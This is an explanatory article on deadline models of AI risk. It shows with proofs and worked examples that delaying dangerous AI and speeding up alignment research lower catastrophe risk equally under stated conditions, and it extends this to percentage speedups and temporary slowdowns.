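# Is a year of AI delay worth a year of faster safety research? The equivalence in deadline models

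## What is a deadline model of AI risk?

A deadline model of AI risk is a simple probability model in which the danger from advanced AI depends on which of two events happens first. One is that researchers finish a method that keeps dangerously capable AI systems safe. The other is that somebody builds the first AI system that could cause a catastrophe, by which writers on the subject mostly mean human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. In the model, a catastrophe happens if the dangerous system comes first, and not otherwise. Nobody knows when either event will happen, so the model gives a probability of catastrophe.

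Some people who worry about AI want to slow the development of dangerous systems. Others would rather speed up safety research, especially on alignment, the problem of building AI systems that pursue the goals their developers intend. A deadline model measures both efforts in years. Under certain conditions, a year of delay in the model lowers the risk exactly as much as getting the safety method a year sooner.

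### The two dates

The alignment date (A) is the date when a method that keeps dangerous AI safe is ready for use. The capability date (C) is the date when AI able to cause the catastrophe first exists. Both dates are uncertain and are measured in years from now.

C is uncertain partly because nobody can foresee the pace of AI research, and partly because people disagree about how capable AI must be to cause the catastrophe. Forecasts on Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, illustrate both problems. In an October 2026 copy of its question list, about 1,900 forecasters put the first general AI system (artificial general intelligence, or AGI) at November 2030, with a range from March 2028 to October 2036. The date for a "weakly general" system, which has to meet a lower standard, was September 2027, so changing the definition alone moves the central forecast by about three years. A forecaster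 who thinks that only superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, could cause the catastrophe would put C later than weak AGI. The same list had 28 months between weak AGI and the first superintelligence, with a range from about 8 months to almost ten years.

A is harder to estimate, because researchers disagree about how much safety work is needed. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, a news report from early 2026, collected their views. Adrià Garriga-Alonso had quit his safety job because he thought current strategies would be enough, which puts A at roughly now. David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, had cut his estimate of the chance of AI-caused extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress on alignment. But Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at the AI company Anthropic, pointed out that today's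 models aren't really superhuman yet. His colleague Evan Hubinger expects the crucial problem to be overseeing systems smarter than people, so on their view the evidence so far comes from the easy part of alignment.

Under the definition of A, a method that works on present models counts only if it also works on the systems that arrive at C. Estimates of how much work remains are rough. The essay *how hard a problem is alignment my opinionated answer* guesses that the field might be 10% done, based mostly on progress over the last five years or so. If that whole tenth took five years, the rest would take another 45 at the same pace, which is far from "roughly now". *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) notes that nobody has measured how much protection a given amount of safety research provides.

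### From two dates to a risk

The rule that joins the dates is that catastrophe happens exactly when C comes before A. The risk (R) is therefore the probability that the capability date comes first:

$$R = P(A > C)$$

A > C is the bad case, because it means that the alignment date comes after C. The chance that alignment comes first is 1 − R.

Forecasts tend to give the complement of R, the probability that safety research succeeds in time. Metaculus' *Will the control problem be solved* asks whether researchers will solve the control problem (alignment, plus other ways of keeping AI in check) before anyone creates a "weak" AGI. The median answer from 212 forecasters was 1%, and the mean was 4.5%. If weak AGI is the dangerous threshold, the median implies that R is 99%, not 1%.

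The choice of threshold matters as much as the direction of the inequality. Metaculus' April 2022 essay *AI safety and timelines* reported a 10% chance that the control problem would be solved before the first AGI, and noted that the question also resolves "no" if the solution arrives after AGI but before superintelligence. If C is set at superintelligence instead, those cases count as safe.

It helps to fold the two dates into one number. The shortfall (D) is the alignment date minus the capability date, in years:

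$$D = A - C$$

It is positive when alignment is late, so R is also the probability that D is above zero. Some invented pairs of dates:

| Alignment date (A) | Capability date (C) | Shortfall (D) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8 | −3 | safe |
| 9 | 6 | +3 | catastrophe |
| 6.5 | 6 | +0.5 | catastrophe |
| 30 | 35 | −5 | safe |

In a deadline model, safety depends on whether alignment is solved before dangerous AI arrives. Solving alignment in 30 years is soon enough if dangerous AI takes 35, but solving it in six and a half years is too late if dangerous AI takes six. Missing the deadline by six months is as bad as missing it by three years.

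Each row describes one way the world might go. A real judgement spreads probability over many of them. Suppose, purely for illustration, that A follows a normal distribution (the bell curve) with a mean of 9 years and a standard deviation of 4, that C follows one with a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 3, and that the two are independent. Then D is normal too. Its mean is 9 − 6 = 3 years. Its standard deviation is the square root of 4² + 3², which is 5. Zero lies 3/5 of a standard deviation below the mean, and a normal variable lands above such a point about 73% of the time. So R is about 73% in this invented case, and alignment comes first in the other 27%. The best guess has alignment three years late, yet more than a quarter of the probability is still on the safe side, because both dates could easily be off by several years. (Bell curves also put a sliver of probability on dates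 in the past, about 1% for A and 2% for C. For an illustration that does no harm.)

### Where the idea comes from

The idea that the *order* of inventions matters predates these models. In *Existential Risks*, Nick Bostrom (2002) proposed differential technological development, which means slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangers of other technologies. He proposed this because he doubted that bans would hold. With many independent powers and limited surveillance, he argued, someone will break a ban on a profitable technology, and for something like self-replicating nanobots a single violation could end humanity. He thought people could still influence how fast technologies arrive, and perhaps in what order. He wanted defences against nanotechnology deployed before offensive capabilities spread to many powers. He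 also wanted to promote vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors, and to delay biological weapons for as long as possible.

That gives a direction but no exchange rate. Someone who could either delay a weapon by a year or bring a vaccine forward by a year learns that both are good, but not which is better. Bostrom comes nearest to a rate when he remarks that developments which advance offence and defence equally are neutral for security, but this leaves open what unit to measure the advances in. A deadline model uses years. Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, finds the same gap in his own attempt to restate the principle. He asks for a society that strongly prioritises protective technology, but concedes that this doesn't settle how strong the priority should be.

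Nielsen also complains that people can't agree on which technologies are protective. A missile shield, for example, looks defensive but can make a first strike more tempting. AI itself is the most awkward case. In 2002 Bostrom listed superintelligence among the technologies to develop early, because it could help with other risks, including nanotechnology. A deadline model can't account for that benefit, because it treats capable AI as dangerous from the start and includes no other danger.

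McAleese (2022) made an early attempt to include the other dangers, by asking how the arrival date of superintelligence affects total existential risk. He guessed that a year of alignment research lowers the risk from AI by about one percentage point, while a year of waiting adds only about 0.003 points from things like asteroids and nuclear war. Those numbers strongly favor delay, but the case is less clear once engineered pandemics and other new technologies are included, because he thought their combined risk over the century might be about as large as that from AI. A later working paper, Bostrom (2026), weighs the interests of people already alive and finds that even a high chance of catastrophe is often worth accepting to get superintelligence sooner. R covers only the AI catastrophe, so it can't settle this argument about timing.

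### A worked example: safety research before AGI

In *How Do AI Timelines Affect Giving Now vs. Later?*, Michael Dickens (2021) built a deadline model to work out whether funders of safety research should spend faster if AGI might come soon.

In the model, all the donors act as one and start with a fixed pot of capital. Once per decade, over two centuries, they choose how much of it to spend on safety research, and the remainder earns a return. AGI arrives at an unknown date, and making it safe takes an unknown amount of research. If the donors have paid for enough research by the time AGI arrives, it is friendly. If they haven't, everyone dies. The donors can turn any amount of money into research instantly, and they want to buy nothing else before AGI. If AGI is friendly, they get a benefit equal to the logarithm of their remaining capital.

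Both unknowns follow log-normal distributions, which allow only positive values and have a long upper tail. Dickens wanted the long tail because he thought that even with a median of 30 years for AGI, there should be a real chance that it takes 300. Under this distribution, the longer AGI fails to appear, the longer one should expect to keep waiting. The user supplies the starting capital, the rate of return, and a median and standard deviation for each unknown.

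With a median AGI date around 2050, the best plan was to invest everything at first and start spending when the median date was a few decades away, with spending peaking at about 3% of capital a year. With a median ten years away, the best plan was to spend 5% a year in the first decade and 1–2% a year after that. With a median 100 years away, it was to spend nothing for 50 years. Shorter timelines therefore meant faster spending, though never very fast. Dickens calls this a toy model and warns that any of its assumptions could be wrong.

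The logarithm complicates the model. An earlier draft simply minimised R, the probability of extinction. It favoured the same direction but called for far more spending, under some conditions the whole budget at once. Dickens thought this result came too easily, since the donors had nothing else to spend money on, so he gave leftover money a value. William Kiely objected in the comments that if a friendly AGI secures the future, leftover money hardly matters compared with the chance of getting one. Kiely is right for anyone whose question is about R, because the donors in the revised model will accept a little more risk of extinction in exchange for more money left afterwards.

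*Against racing to AGI* (2025) still uses the race picture, borrowing a toy model from Joe Carlsmith in which technical safety research extends a "safety range" while AI research pushes out a "capability frontier". That model tracks both levels as they move, whereas a deadline model includes only the dates on which each crosses a threshold.

### What the model leaves out

Reducing AI risk to two dates means assuming that both changes happen abruptly, with AI going from harmless to able to end the world and alignment going from an open problem to a finished method. In the Transformer report, Leike describes a much more gradual process, in which safeguards evolve step by step along with the models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, is closer to the threshold view. He expects problems to become especially likely as systems go from less powerful than humans to more powerful.

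The model also assumes that a safety method protects completely if it is ready by C, provided developers use it, and that a method only nine-tenths finished by then gives no protection. Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, dropped this all-or-nothing assumption in a later model of the donor's question. In their model, the chance of success when AGI arrives rises along an S-shaped curve as people become more prepared, so being nearly ready is worth something.

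In a deadline model, there is no harm before the deadline, and no danger remains if it passes safely. In Gan's model, the danger adds up month by month, and safety knowledge scales it down.

Forecasters don't seem to believe the strict rule either. If weak AGI were the dangerous threshold, the 1% chance of solving the control problem first would imply near-certain catastrophe. Yet the Metaculus forecast that humans will be extinct five years after AGI is also 1%. Different and fairly small groups answered the two questions, extinction is narrower than catastrophe, and nobody would survive to get credit for correctly predicting extinction. These factors could explain some gap, but probably not one between 99% and 1%. More likely, most forecasters think the world can survive weak AGI with the control problem unsolved, either because the dangerous threshold is higher or because incomplete safety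 methods remove much of the risk.

### Moving a date and changing the research

People can change A only indirectly, by hiring researchers, buying them computing power or funding a new laboratory. The effect on A depends on how much research the problem turns out to need. Dickens's donors, for example, choose a spending schedule, and the alignment date follows from that schedule and a research requirement they don't know.

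In another hypothetical case, safety researchers complete 5 units of work a year and alignment needs either 10 units or 100, so the alignment date is either 2 or 20 years away. Doubling the workforce reduces that to 1 or 10 years. This brings the alignment date forward by one year if the problem is easy and by ten if it is hard, so "we sped up alignment by a year" describes only one of the two outcomes. A pure shift, by contrast, moves one date by the same amount in every possible outcome and leaves the other date unchanged.

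C works the same way. A one-year halt is close to a pure one-year shift if every developer resumes exactly where it stopped. A tax on AI chips that slows progress by a tenth is not a pure shift, because the delay is longer the further away dangerous AI already was.

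## Why does a year of capability delay equal a year of safety acceleration?

A pure one-year shift can make C a year later or A a year sooner. The table applies each change to the four invented pairs of dates from earlier, with the alignment date first.

| Dates before (A and C) | Capability a year later | Alignment a year sooner | Outcome after either change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 8 | 5 and 9 | 4 and 8 | safe, as before |
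| 9 and 6 | 9 and 7 | 8 and 6 | catastrophe, as before |
| 6.5 and 6 | 6.5 and 7 | 5.5 and 6 | now safe |
| 30 and 35 | 30 and 36 | 29 and 35 | safe, as before |

Delaying capabilities by a year rescues the same outcomes as finishing alignment a year earlier, those in which alignment would have missed the deadline by a year or less. If alignment was going to be six months late, either change makes it arrive in time. If it was going to be three years late, it still misses the deadline, and an outcome that was already safe stays safe.

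### The proof

Let d be the size of the shift in years. Delaying capability by d replaces C with C + d, so the risk becomes

$$P(A > C + d) = P(A - C > d) = P(D > d)$$

Bringing alignment forward by d replaces A with A − d, so the risk becomes

$$P(A - d > C) = P(A - C > d) = P(D > d)$$

Both lines end in the same expression, so the risk is the same. The result follows from the definition of R just by moving a term across an inequality.

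The two probabilities are equal because a year of delay and a year of acceleration prevent the same catastrophes. On a graph with C on the horizontal axis and A on the vertical axis, each possible outcome is a dot, and the catastrophes are the dots above the diagonal line where A equals C. A year of delay moves every dot one unit to the right, and a year of acceleration moves every dot one unit down. Because the line has a slope of 1, both moves bring the same dots onto or below it.

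People who write about AI strategy already use parts of this informally. Larsen, Wasil and Jimenez argue that more alignment researchers should work on "buying time", and their first reason is that a one-year delay gives the whole alignment community an extra year. The blog post *“Endgame safety” for AGI* applies the idea in reverse. It responds to people who want to get close to AGI quickly because some safety work is only possible then. It argues that hurrying is basically equivalent to having all the alignment and strategy researchers hibernate for some number of years and then go back to work. In a deadline model the equivalence is exact, because P(A > C − N) and P(A + N > C) are the same probability for any number of years N.

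R therefore depends on the two dates only through their difference, so moving both back by ten years leaves R unchanged. A later date for dangerous AI is safer only if the date for alignment moves back by less. Bostrom's remark that equal advances in offence and defence are neutral for security holds exactly here if advances are measured in years.

### The invented example, year by year

In the invented example with bell curves, D starts with a mean of 9 − 6 = 3 years and a standard deviation of 5 years, so R is 72.6%.

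A one-year delay raises the mean of C to 7, so the mean of D is 9 − 7 = 2. A one-year acceleration lowers the mean of A to 8, so the mean of D is 8 − 6, which is also 2. The standard deviation of D stays at 5 in both cases, because adding a constant to an uncertain quantity doesn't change its spread. Zero is then 2/5 of a standard deviation below the mean, and the chance that D is above zero is 65.5%. Larger shifts work the same way. The figures below illustrate the arithmetic and aren't estimates of real risk. The last column is calculated from unrounded values.

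| Shift of either date (years) | Mean shortfall (years) | Risk | Reduction from the latest year (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 72.6% | |
| 1 | 2 | 65.5% | 7.0 |
| 2 | 1 | 57.9% | 7.6 |
| 3 | 0 | 50.0% | 7.9 |
| 4 | −1 | 42.1% | 7.9 |
| 5 | −2 | 34.5% | 7.6 |
| 10 | −7 | 8.1% | 3.4 |

The third and fourth years of a shift are the most valuable, because the most likely shortfalls are around three years. By the tenth year, fewer bad outcomes are left for a further shift to prevent. Reducing R to 5% would take a shift of about 11 years.

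But at every point in the table, one more year of delay lowers the risk by as much as one more year of faster alignment research. Suppose a treaty has already delayed dangerous AI by three years. A fourth year of delay would lower the risk by 7.9 points, and so would a first year of faster alignment research. Within this model, diminishing returns to delay are therefore no reason to switch to research, because the returns to research diminish equally.

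### What a small shift is worth

Most projects could at best move a date by weeks or months, so it helps to know the value of a small shift. Write R(s) for the risk after a shift of s years. Then

$$R(s) = P(D > s), \qquad \frac{dR}{ds} = -f_D(s)$$

where f_D is the probability density of the shortfall, the height of its bell curve. At the starting point, s = 0, the marginal value of a year is therefore the density of D at zero. In the invented example that is

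$$f_D(0) = \frac{1}{5\sqrt{2\pi}}\, e^{-\frac{1}{2}(3/5)^2} \approx 0.067$$

or about 6.7 percentage points a year. (The whole first year is worth slightly more, 7.0 points, because the curve rises on the way from zero to three.) One month is worth about 0.56 points.

The density at zero is high when many outcomes are nearly tied. A month's shift changes the result only if alignment was going to be late by less than a month, which happens in about one outcome in 180 here. For independent dates, one can find the same number by going through the calendar:

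$$f_D(0) = \int f_A(t)\, f_C(t)\, dt$$

This sums, over every date t, the chance that both events happen around t. It is large when the two bell curves overlap heavily, and small when they are far apart or when either is very flat.

So the level of risk alone doesn't determine the value of a year. Someone who expects alignment three years early, with the same spread, has an R of 27.4% and gains the same 6.7 points per year from a small shift as someone who expects it three years late. Someone nearly certain of the outcome, either way, gains little from the first year. The Metaculus median implies a 99% risk if weak AGI is the dangerous threshold. If we also assume, without evidence, that D is normal with a standard deviation of 5, the mean shortfall is about 11.6 years. The first year of delay or acceleration then lowers R from 99% to 98.3%, while the twelfth lowers it by about 8 points.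 On those assumptions, a pessimist has little reason to want a short pause but good reason to want a very long one, or an equally large advance in alignment.

The published guess closest to a marginal value is much lower. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, put the chance of catastrophe at 50% if someone had built superintelligence in 2022. He guessed that alignment would take about 50 more years and assumed that the risk would fall in a straight line to roughly zero over that time, or one percentage point a year. In a deadline model, this means a 50% chance that alignment needs no more work, with the other 50% spread evenly over the next 50 years. A near-tie is then equally likely whenever superintelligence arrives in that period, so every year is worth one point. McAleese was unsure about the straight line. He thought that easy discoveries might run out,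 which would make the early years count for more, but that a growing number of researchers might speed up progress later.

The density may also not exist. If one discovery might lead to both dangerous AI and the alignment method on the same day, the shortfall has a positive probability of being exactly zero, and no single rate describes the effect of a small shift. Delay and acceleration are still equal, because the proof doesn't use a density.

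### Adding shifts together

Now let capability move c years later and alignment a years sooner. Catastrophe happens when

$$A - a > C + c, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad D > a + c$$

Delay and acceleration therefore add, so six months of each has the same effect as a year of either. In the invented example, this brings R to 65.5%.

The rule also covers projects that speed up both alignment and dangerous capability. Research on getting models to follow instructions, for instance, could make them both easier to control and more capable. If a project brings alignment forward by 8 months and dangerous capability forward by 5, its net shift is 8 − 5 = 3 months, and R falls from 72.6% to 70.9%. If the two numbers are swapped, the net shift is −3 months and R rises to 74.2%. The result depends on how accurate these estimates are, and critics of this kind of accounting object that extra research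 doesn't bring A forward if the remaining work must be done in sequence.

The right way to combine a delay with an acceleration is to add the years and then convert the total into risk, rather than add the two risk reductions. In the invented example, a ten-year delay would cut R by 64.5 points, and so would a ten-year acceleration. Together they can't cut it by 129 points, because there are only 72.6 to remove.

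### Other distributions and shared uncertainty

The proof doesn't assume normal distributions, so the equivalence also holds in models like the one in *Safety timelines*. The post describes a meeting in London where fourteen people drew their forecasts for AGI and then tried to do the same for alignment. Few had ever thought about the second question, and those who answered put the end of their timelines at 2037. The post turns this into a normal distribution centred on 2037, with a standard deviation of ten years, and compares it with Metaculus' forecast for AGI, which can have any shape. The shortfall therefore needn't be normal, but delaying the AGI forecast by a year still has the same effect as moving the alignment curve from 2037 to 2036.

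Nor do the dates have to be independent, which is fortunate, because they probably aren't. If the whole of AI research turns out harder than people expect, both dates are likely to be late. If researchers come to understand neural networks much better, both might be early. Suppose that A and C in the invented example have a correlation of 0.5. The mean of D is still 3, but its variance is now

$$4^2 + 3^2 - 2 \times 0.5 \times 4 \times 3 = 13$$

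so its standard deviation is about 3.6 instead of 5. R rises to 79.7%, because an early alignment date now tends to come with an early capability date, and alignment is less likely to make up its three years. A one-year shift brings R down to 71.0%, whichever date moves. The correlation changes what the year is worth (8.7 points instead of 7.0), but changes it equally for delay and acceleration.

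After a three-year shift, the correlation no longer affects the level of risk. The mean shortfall is then zero, so half the bell curve lies on each side and R is 50% with or without the correlation. A similar result holds for a family of skewed distributions that take only positive values. *A new unit-bimodal distribution based on correlated Birnbaum-Saunders random variables* (2024) derives the probability that one of two correlated quantities with such distributions exceeds the other. When the two have the same median, that probability is one half at every correlation short of perfect.

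### The same calculation in engineering

Reliability statisticians call this kind of problem the stress-strength model. A part has an uncertain strength and faces an uncertain stress, and it fails if the stress is greater. The problem is usually written as P(X < Y), and *The stress-strength model and its generalizations* (Kotz, Lumelʹskiĭ and Pensky, 2003) covers its theory and uses. *Shiha Distribution* (2026), a recent example, defines reliability as the probability that strength exceeds stress, and the probability of failure as the probability that stress exceeds strength.

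In a deadline model, the capability date is the strength, since it is how long the world can wait, and the alignment date is the stress. R here is the chance of failure, although engineers use it for the chance that the part survives. Making a beam able to carry one more tonne lowers its chance of failure exactly as much as taking a tonne off its load, if each change is the same size in every case and neither affects anything else.

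Some reliability models are about dates too. *Marshall-Olkin exponential shock model covering all range of dependence* (2020) takes X and Y to be two failure times that may depend on each other, and treats them as competing risks, so that what counts is which comes first. The probability that X wins is a running total, over time, of the chance that X has happened with Y still to come. For AI the total is

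$$R = \int f_C(t)\, P(A > t \mid C = t)\, dt$$

where each date contributes the chance that dangerous AI arrives then, multiplied by the chance that alignment is still unsolved if it does. This gives the same R as before and also shows when the danger falls. In the invented example with independent dates, about 45 of the 72.6 points come from outcomes in which dangerous AI arrives within six years.

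### The conditions

A year of delay and a year of acceleration are equivalent if each provides the same one-year shift in every outcome. An average shift of one year is not enough. For example, if alignment is equally likely to be six months late or five years late, R is 100%. A treaty that delays dangerous AI by two years in the six-month case and not at all in the five-year case delays it by one year on average and cuts R to 50%. A treaty that delays it by two years only in the five-year case has the same average, but R stays at 100%. Strictly, the shift can vary between outcomes as long as the delay and the acceleration vary in the same way, but two real policies will rarely match like that, so it is safer to require the same fixed shift in every outcome.

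The equivalence also requires that moving one date leaves the other where it was. A causal link between the dates would break this condition, for instance if safety researchers need the newest models to experiment on and a halt leaves them without any. The dates can still be correlated, because a correlation only describes how they vary together before anyone intervenes.

Finally, harm must depend only on which date comes first. The forum post *Slower tech development can be about ordering, gradualness, or distance from now* distinguishes ordering from two other reasons for wanting slower progress, that a technology might be safer if it develops gradually and that a later arrival leaves more time for protective work already under way. A deadline model includes the benefit of extra time only so far as it lets researchers finish alignment before C, and it omits any benefit from gradualness.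 If gradual progress is safer in itself, a year of delay from stretching out the last stages of development is worth more than a year of faster alignment research.

The value of a delay can be negative if harm depends on more than whether safety research finishes before advanced AI arrives. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) calculates the "value of a month", the amount by which one more month of development time lowers the total hazard that builds up on the way to very advanced AI. In his illustrative baseline, with three companies racing and a 75% probability of catastrophe, the value is 8.3% a month in units of accumulated hazard, or about two percentage points off the probability of catastrophe. Under other assumptions it is negative, because slower development means more months with dangerous systems already in use. In a deadline model, a pure delay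 can never raise the risk, because its marginal value is a probability density, which can't be negative.

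## Does the equivalence hold for percentage speedups?

People often describe the effects of AI safety plans as percentages instead of years. For example, a tool might make safety researchers 10% faster, or a rule might slow AI companies by a fifth. These changes aren't pure shifts, because their effect in years depends on how much work remains. Safety research that runs 10% faster finishes about 0.9 years sooner if it had ten years to go, but about 0.2 years sooner if it had two. Percentages have their own exact equivalence, and small percentage changes can be converted into years.

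The philosopher Toby Ord, in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, draws the same distinction for human progress as a whole, between an "advancement", which brings the entire future forward by a fixed time, and a "speed-up", which compresses it by a factor. With a 1% speed-up, humanity does in 100 years what would have taken 101, and in 1,000 years what would have taken 1,010.

### Multiplying the dates

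Suppose that safety research runs k times as fast from today on, so that A becomes A/k. Alternatively, suppose that dangerous AI takes k times as long to arrive, so that C becomes kC. Then

$$P\left(\frac{A}{k} > C\right) = P(A > kC)$$

because multiplying both sides of an inequality by a positive number doesn't change which side is larger. The dates can have any distributions and can be correlated. The only new requirement is that both dates count from the moment when the change of speed begins.

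A proportional change prevents failure in different cases than a pure shift does. If alignment was due in 33 years and dangerous AI in 31, a 10% speedup delivers alignment in 30 years, which is in time, while a one-year shift leaves it a year late. If alignment was due in 2 years and dangerous AI in 1.5, the one-year shift is enough and the 10% speedup isn't. Whether a shift is enough depends on how many years late alignment was going to be, while for a percentage speedup it depends on the ratio of A to C.

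In the invented example, take k = 1.1. The difference A − 1.1C has a mean of 9 − 6.6 = 2.4 years and a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{4^2 + 1.1^2 \times 3^2} \approx 5.19$$

so R falls from 72.6% to 67.8%. That is the result of making safety research 10% faster, and also of making dangerous AI take 10% longer.

Making capability progress 10% slower gives a slightly different result. If dangerous AI takes 1.1 times as long, progress is running at 1/1.1 of its old speed, or about 91%. If progress ran at 90% of its old speed, dangerous AI would take 1.11 times as long, and R would be 67.3%. The gap is small for a 10% change but grows quickly for larger changes, as these illustrative figures show.

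| Safety research faster by | Capability speed with the same effect | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 91% of normal | 67.8% |
| 50% | 67% of normal | 50.0% |
| 100% | 50% of normal | 33.9% |

A 50% slowdown in capability is therefore worth as much as a 100% speedup in safety research. A 100% slowdown would stop dangerous AI from ever arriving, which no finite speedup can match.

Percentage speedups scale the time until each date instead of shifting the date by a fixed amount. If AI tools make both kinds of research 30% faster, both times shrink by the same factor and R doesn't change. *Against racing to AGI* argues in these proportional terms that a race leaves less time for safety work, because if companies replace their AI systems twice as quickly, researchers can use each generation for only half as long. In the invented example, doubling the speed of capability progress raises R to 92.0%,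 and safety research would also have to double its speed to bring R back to 72.6%. The paper predicts that the race will make that harder, because competition pulls both people and AI labor away from safety.

### Converting a percentage into years

To compare a 10% speedup with a six-month delay, we need to convert one into the other. Let e be a small fraction, such as 0.1, by which safety research becomes faster. This saves roughly eA years, so it rescues the outcomes in which alignment was going to be late by less than eA. For small e these are nearly all close to ties, and the fall in risk is approximately

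$$f_D(0) \times e \times E[A \mid A = C]$$

The last factor is the average alignment date among the outcomes in which the two dates tie. A small pure shift of s years lowers the risk by about f_D(0) × s. Setting the two equal gives

$$s = e \times E[A \mid A = C]$$

So a speedup by a fraction e is worth a shift of e times the average remaining time in the tied outcomes.

For two independent normal dates, that average lies between the two means, with each mean weighted by the variance of the *other* date:

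$$\frac{9 \times 3^2 + 6 \times 4^2}{3^2 + 4^2} = \frac{177}{25} = 7.08 \text{ years}$$

A 10% speedup is then worth about 0.7 years. The formula gives 0.71 years, but the pure shift that brings R to the same 67.8% is 0.69 years, because the formula is exact only for infinitesimal speedups. A one-year shift is worth a speedup of about 15%.

Taking 10% of the overall mean of A, which is 9 years, gives the wrong value for a 10% speedup (0.9 years), because that mean includes many outcomes in which saving time makes no difference. If alignment was due in 18 years and dangerous AI in 5, a 10% speedup saves 1.8 years, but alignment is still 11.2 years late. The speedup saves the most time when alignment is furthest away, which is also when alignment is least likely to be nearly in time. In the invented example, the correlation between A and the shortfall is 0.8.

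Engineers have a general version of this result. Au and Cao (2025), in *Reliability Sensitivity with Response Gradient*, consider a system that fails when a response, such as the stress on a beam, exceeds a threshold. They prove that as a design parameter changes, the probability of failure changes at a rate equal to the density of the response at the threshold times the parameter's average effect on the response, given that the response is at the threshold. The average must be conditional because the effect can be random and correlated with the response. In a deadline model, the response is D, the threshold is zero, and the effect of a percentage speedup is proportional to A.

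Their method also works when there is no simple formula. A forecaster can simulate many pairs of dates and average the remaining time over the pairs that nearly tie. Au and Cao note that a narrower band for near ties reduces bias but makes the estimate noisier.

The number of years a percentage speedup is worth depends on how far away the dates are, even when R doesn't. Suppose we add ten years to both dates in the invented example, so that their means are 19 and 16. R is still 72.6%, and a one-year shift still lowers it by 7.0 points. But ties now happen after 17.08 years on average, so a 10% speedup is worth about 1.7 years and lowers R by about 12 points instead of about 5. Two people can therefore agree about the risk and the value of a year but disagree about the value of a percentage speedup because one of them has longer timelines.

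The same dependence affects claims about how much time a slowdown would add. Gan cites Amodei's argument that slowing capability gains could give safety work another year or two. In the invented example, a lasting slowdown to 87% of normal speed has the same effect on R as a one-year delay, and a slowdown to 76% matches a two-year delay. But Gan's own scenario covers only the last stretch of development, which takes 18 months at full speed. Extending that to 30 months means averaging 60% of full speed, so a slowdown that starts late must be much harsher to produce a year's delay.

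### Constant yearly chances

The formulas are simplest if each date has a constant chance of arriving per unit of time. Let alignment arrive at rate a and dangerous capability at rate c, independently. A rate of 0.1 a year means that alignment has about a 9.5% chance of arriving in the first year, and the same chance in any later year if researchers still haven't solved it. Whenever the first arrival happens, the chance that it is dangerous AI is that event's share of the total rate, so

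$$R = \frac{c}{a + c}$$

With a = 0.1 and c = 0.2, R is 66.7%. Doubling a lowers R to 0.2/0.4 = 50%, and halving c lowers it to 0.1/0.2 = 50%. Doubling a, the rate at which alignment arrives, halves every waiting time for alignment, so this is the scale symmetry again with k = 2.

A one-year delay gives researchers a year in which dangerous AI can't arrive. They fail to solve alignment in that year with probability e^(−a), where e is now the base of natural logarithms. If they fail, the situation is exactly what it was before the delay, because a constant rate has no memory. The new risk is therefore

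$$R \times e^{-a} = 66.7\% \times e^{-0.1} \approx 60.3\%$$

Bringing alignment forward by a year gives the same answer, as the original proof requires. (If alignment was due within the year, it counts as ready today.) The multiplier contains a but not c, because the extra year's value depends on how likely researchers are to finish during it. Each further year multiplies R by the same factor, so the first year is always the most valuable, whereas with the bell curves the third and fourth years were the most valuable.

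Ties also come much earlier here. The mean alignment date is ten years and the mean capability date is five, but the average tie is at 1/(a + c), or 3.3 years, because neither event can have happened before then. So a 10% speedup is worth only a third of a year, rather than the full year that the mean alignment date would suggest. Matching a one-year shift takes a speedup of about 32%, roughly twice the speedup needed in the bell-curve example.

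*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses a related idea in a model of two countries racing to build AGI. The chance that AGI is aligned starts near zero and rises towards certainty with more research time, at a speed set by a fixed "safety learning rate". Each additional period of research adds less than the one before. The model uses one quantity for both the duration of safety research and the time until deployment, so deploying later automatically means more safety research.

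Constant rates are convenient, but they imply that ten years of failed work bring alignment no closer. That assumption might fit a problem that one lucky insight could solve, but it doesn't fit a long programme of work in which each result builds on the last.

### When a percentage cut doesn't stretch the whole timeline

Cutting an input to AI research by some percentage doesn't necessarily make dangerous AI take proportionally longer to arrive. In Gan's scenario, research speed rises with the square root of the computing power (compute) used for it, and total compute doubles every six months. If a company uses only a quarter of the research compute it otherwise would have, its research runs at half the speed it would have had at the same date and level of capability. But total compute quadruples in a year, so the company always has as much research compute as it would otherwise have had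 a year earlier, and it can never fall more than a year behind.

Under Gan's equations, the cut delays a milestone due in 6 months by about 4.4 months and one due in 18 months by about 8.6 months. If it had doubled the time to every milestone, the delays would have been 6 and 18 months. For distant milestones, a permanent percentage cut in compute acts almost like a pure shift.

This helps explain a complaint in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals for slowing American AI companies. One proposal would require companies to use at least 70% of their compute to serve outside customers and 25% for safety research that they publish, which leaves 5% for improving capabilities. The group warns that constant percentages like these gain most of their extra time while AI is still relatively weak. It would prefer to gain the time later, when AI is more dangerous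 but can also help more with alignment. In a strict deadline model, a month gained early counts as much as a month gained late, provided dangerous AI hasn't arrived yet and A doesn't change.

The AI Futures Project also proposes letting companies use only models at least nine months old for AI research. It expects this rule to have larger effects if AI progress would otherwise accelerate quickly. A proportional slowdown, by contrast, adds the least time when dangerous AI would otherwise arrive soon.

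### Temporary changes of speed

Suppose a treaty halves the speed of capability progress for two years, and then the speed returns to normal without any catching up. Companies make one year's worth of progress in those two years, so any dangerous AI that was more than a year away arrives a year late. Dangerous AI that was due in six months arrives in twelve, a delay of only six months. The treaty is a pure one-year shift only if dangerous AI has no chance of arriving during the two slow years.

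More generally, running at a fraction v of normal speed for w years delays later arrivals by w(1 − v) years. A complete halt (v = 0) delays later arrivals by its full length, provided that companies then repeat their full-speed path, as in Gan's model. A one-year halt that begins three years from now does not delay dangerous AI that arrives before then. In the invented example, R falls to 65.9% with the later halt and to 65.5% if the halt starts now.

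Treating the two-year slowdown as a one-year shift is a good approximation when dangerous AI is unlikely to come soon. In the bell-curve example, the error is less than a tenth of a percentage point. With constant rates of 0.1 and 0.2, dangerous AI has an 18% chance of being due within the first year, and the slowdown brings R to 61.2%, compared with 60.3% for the one-year shift.

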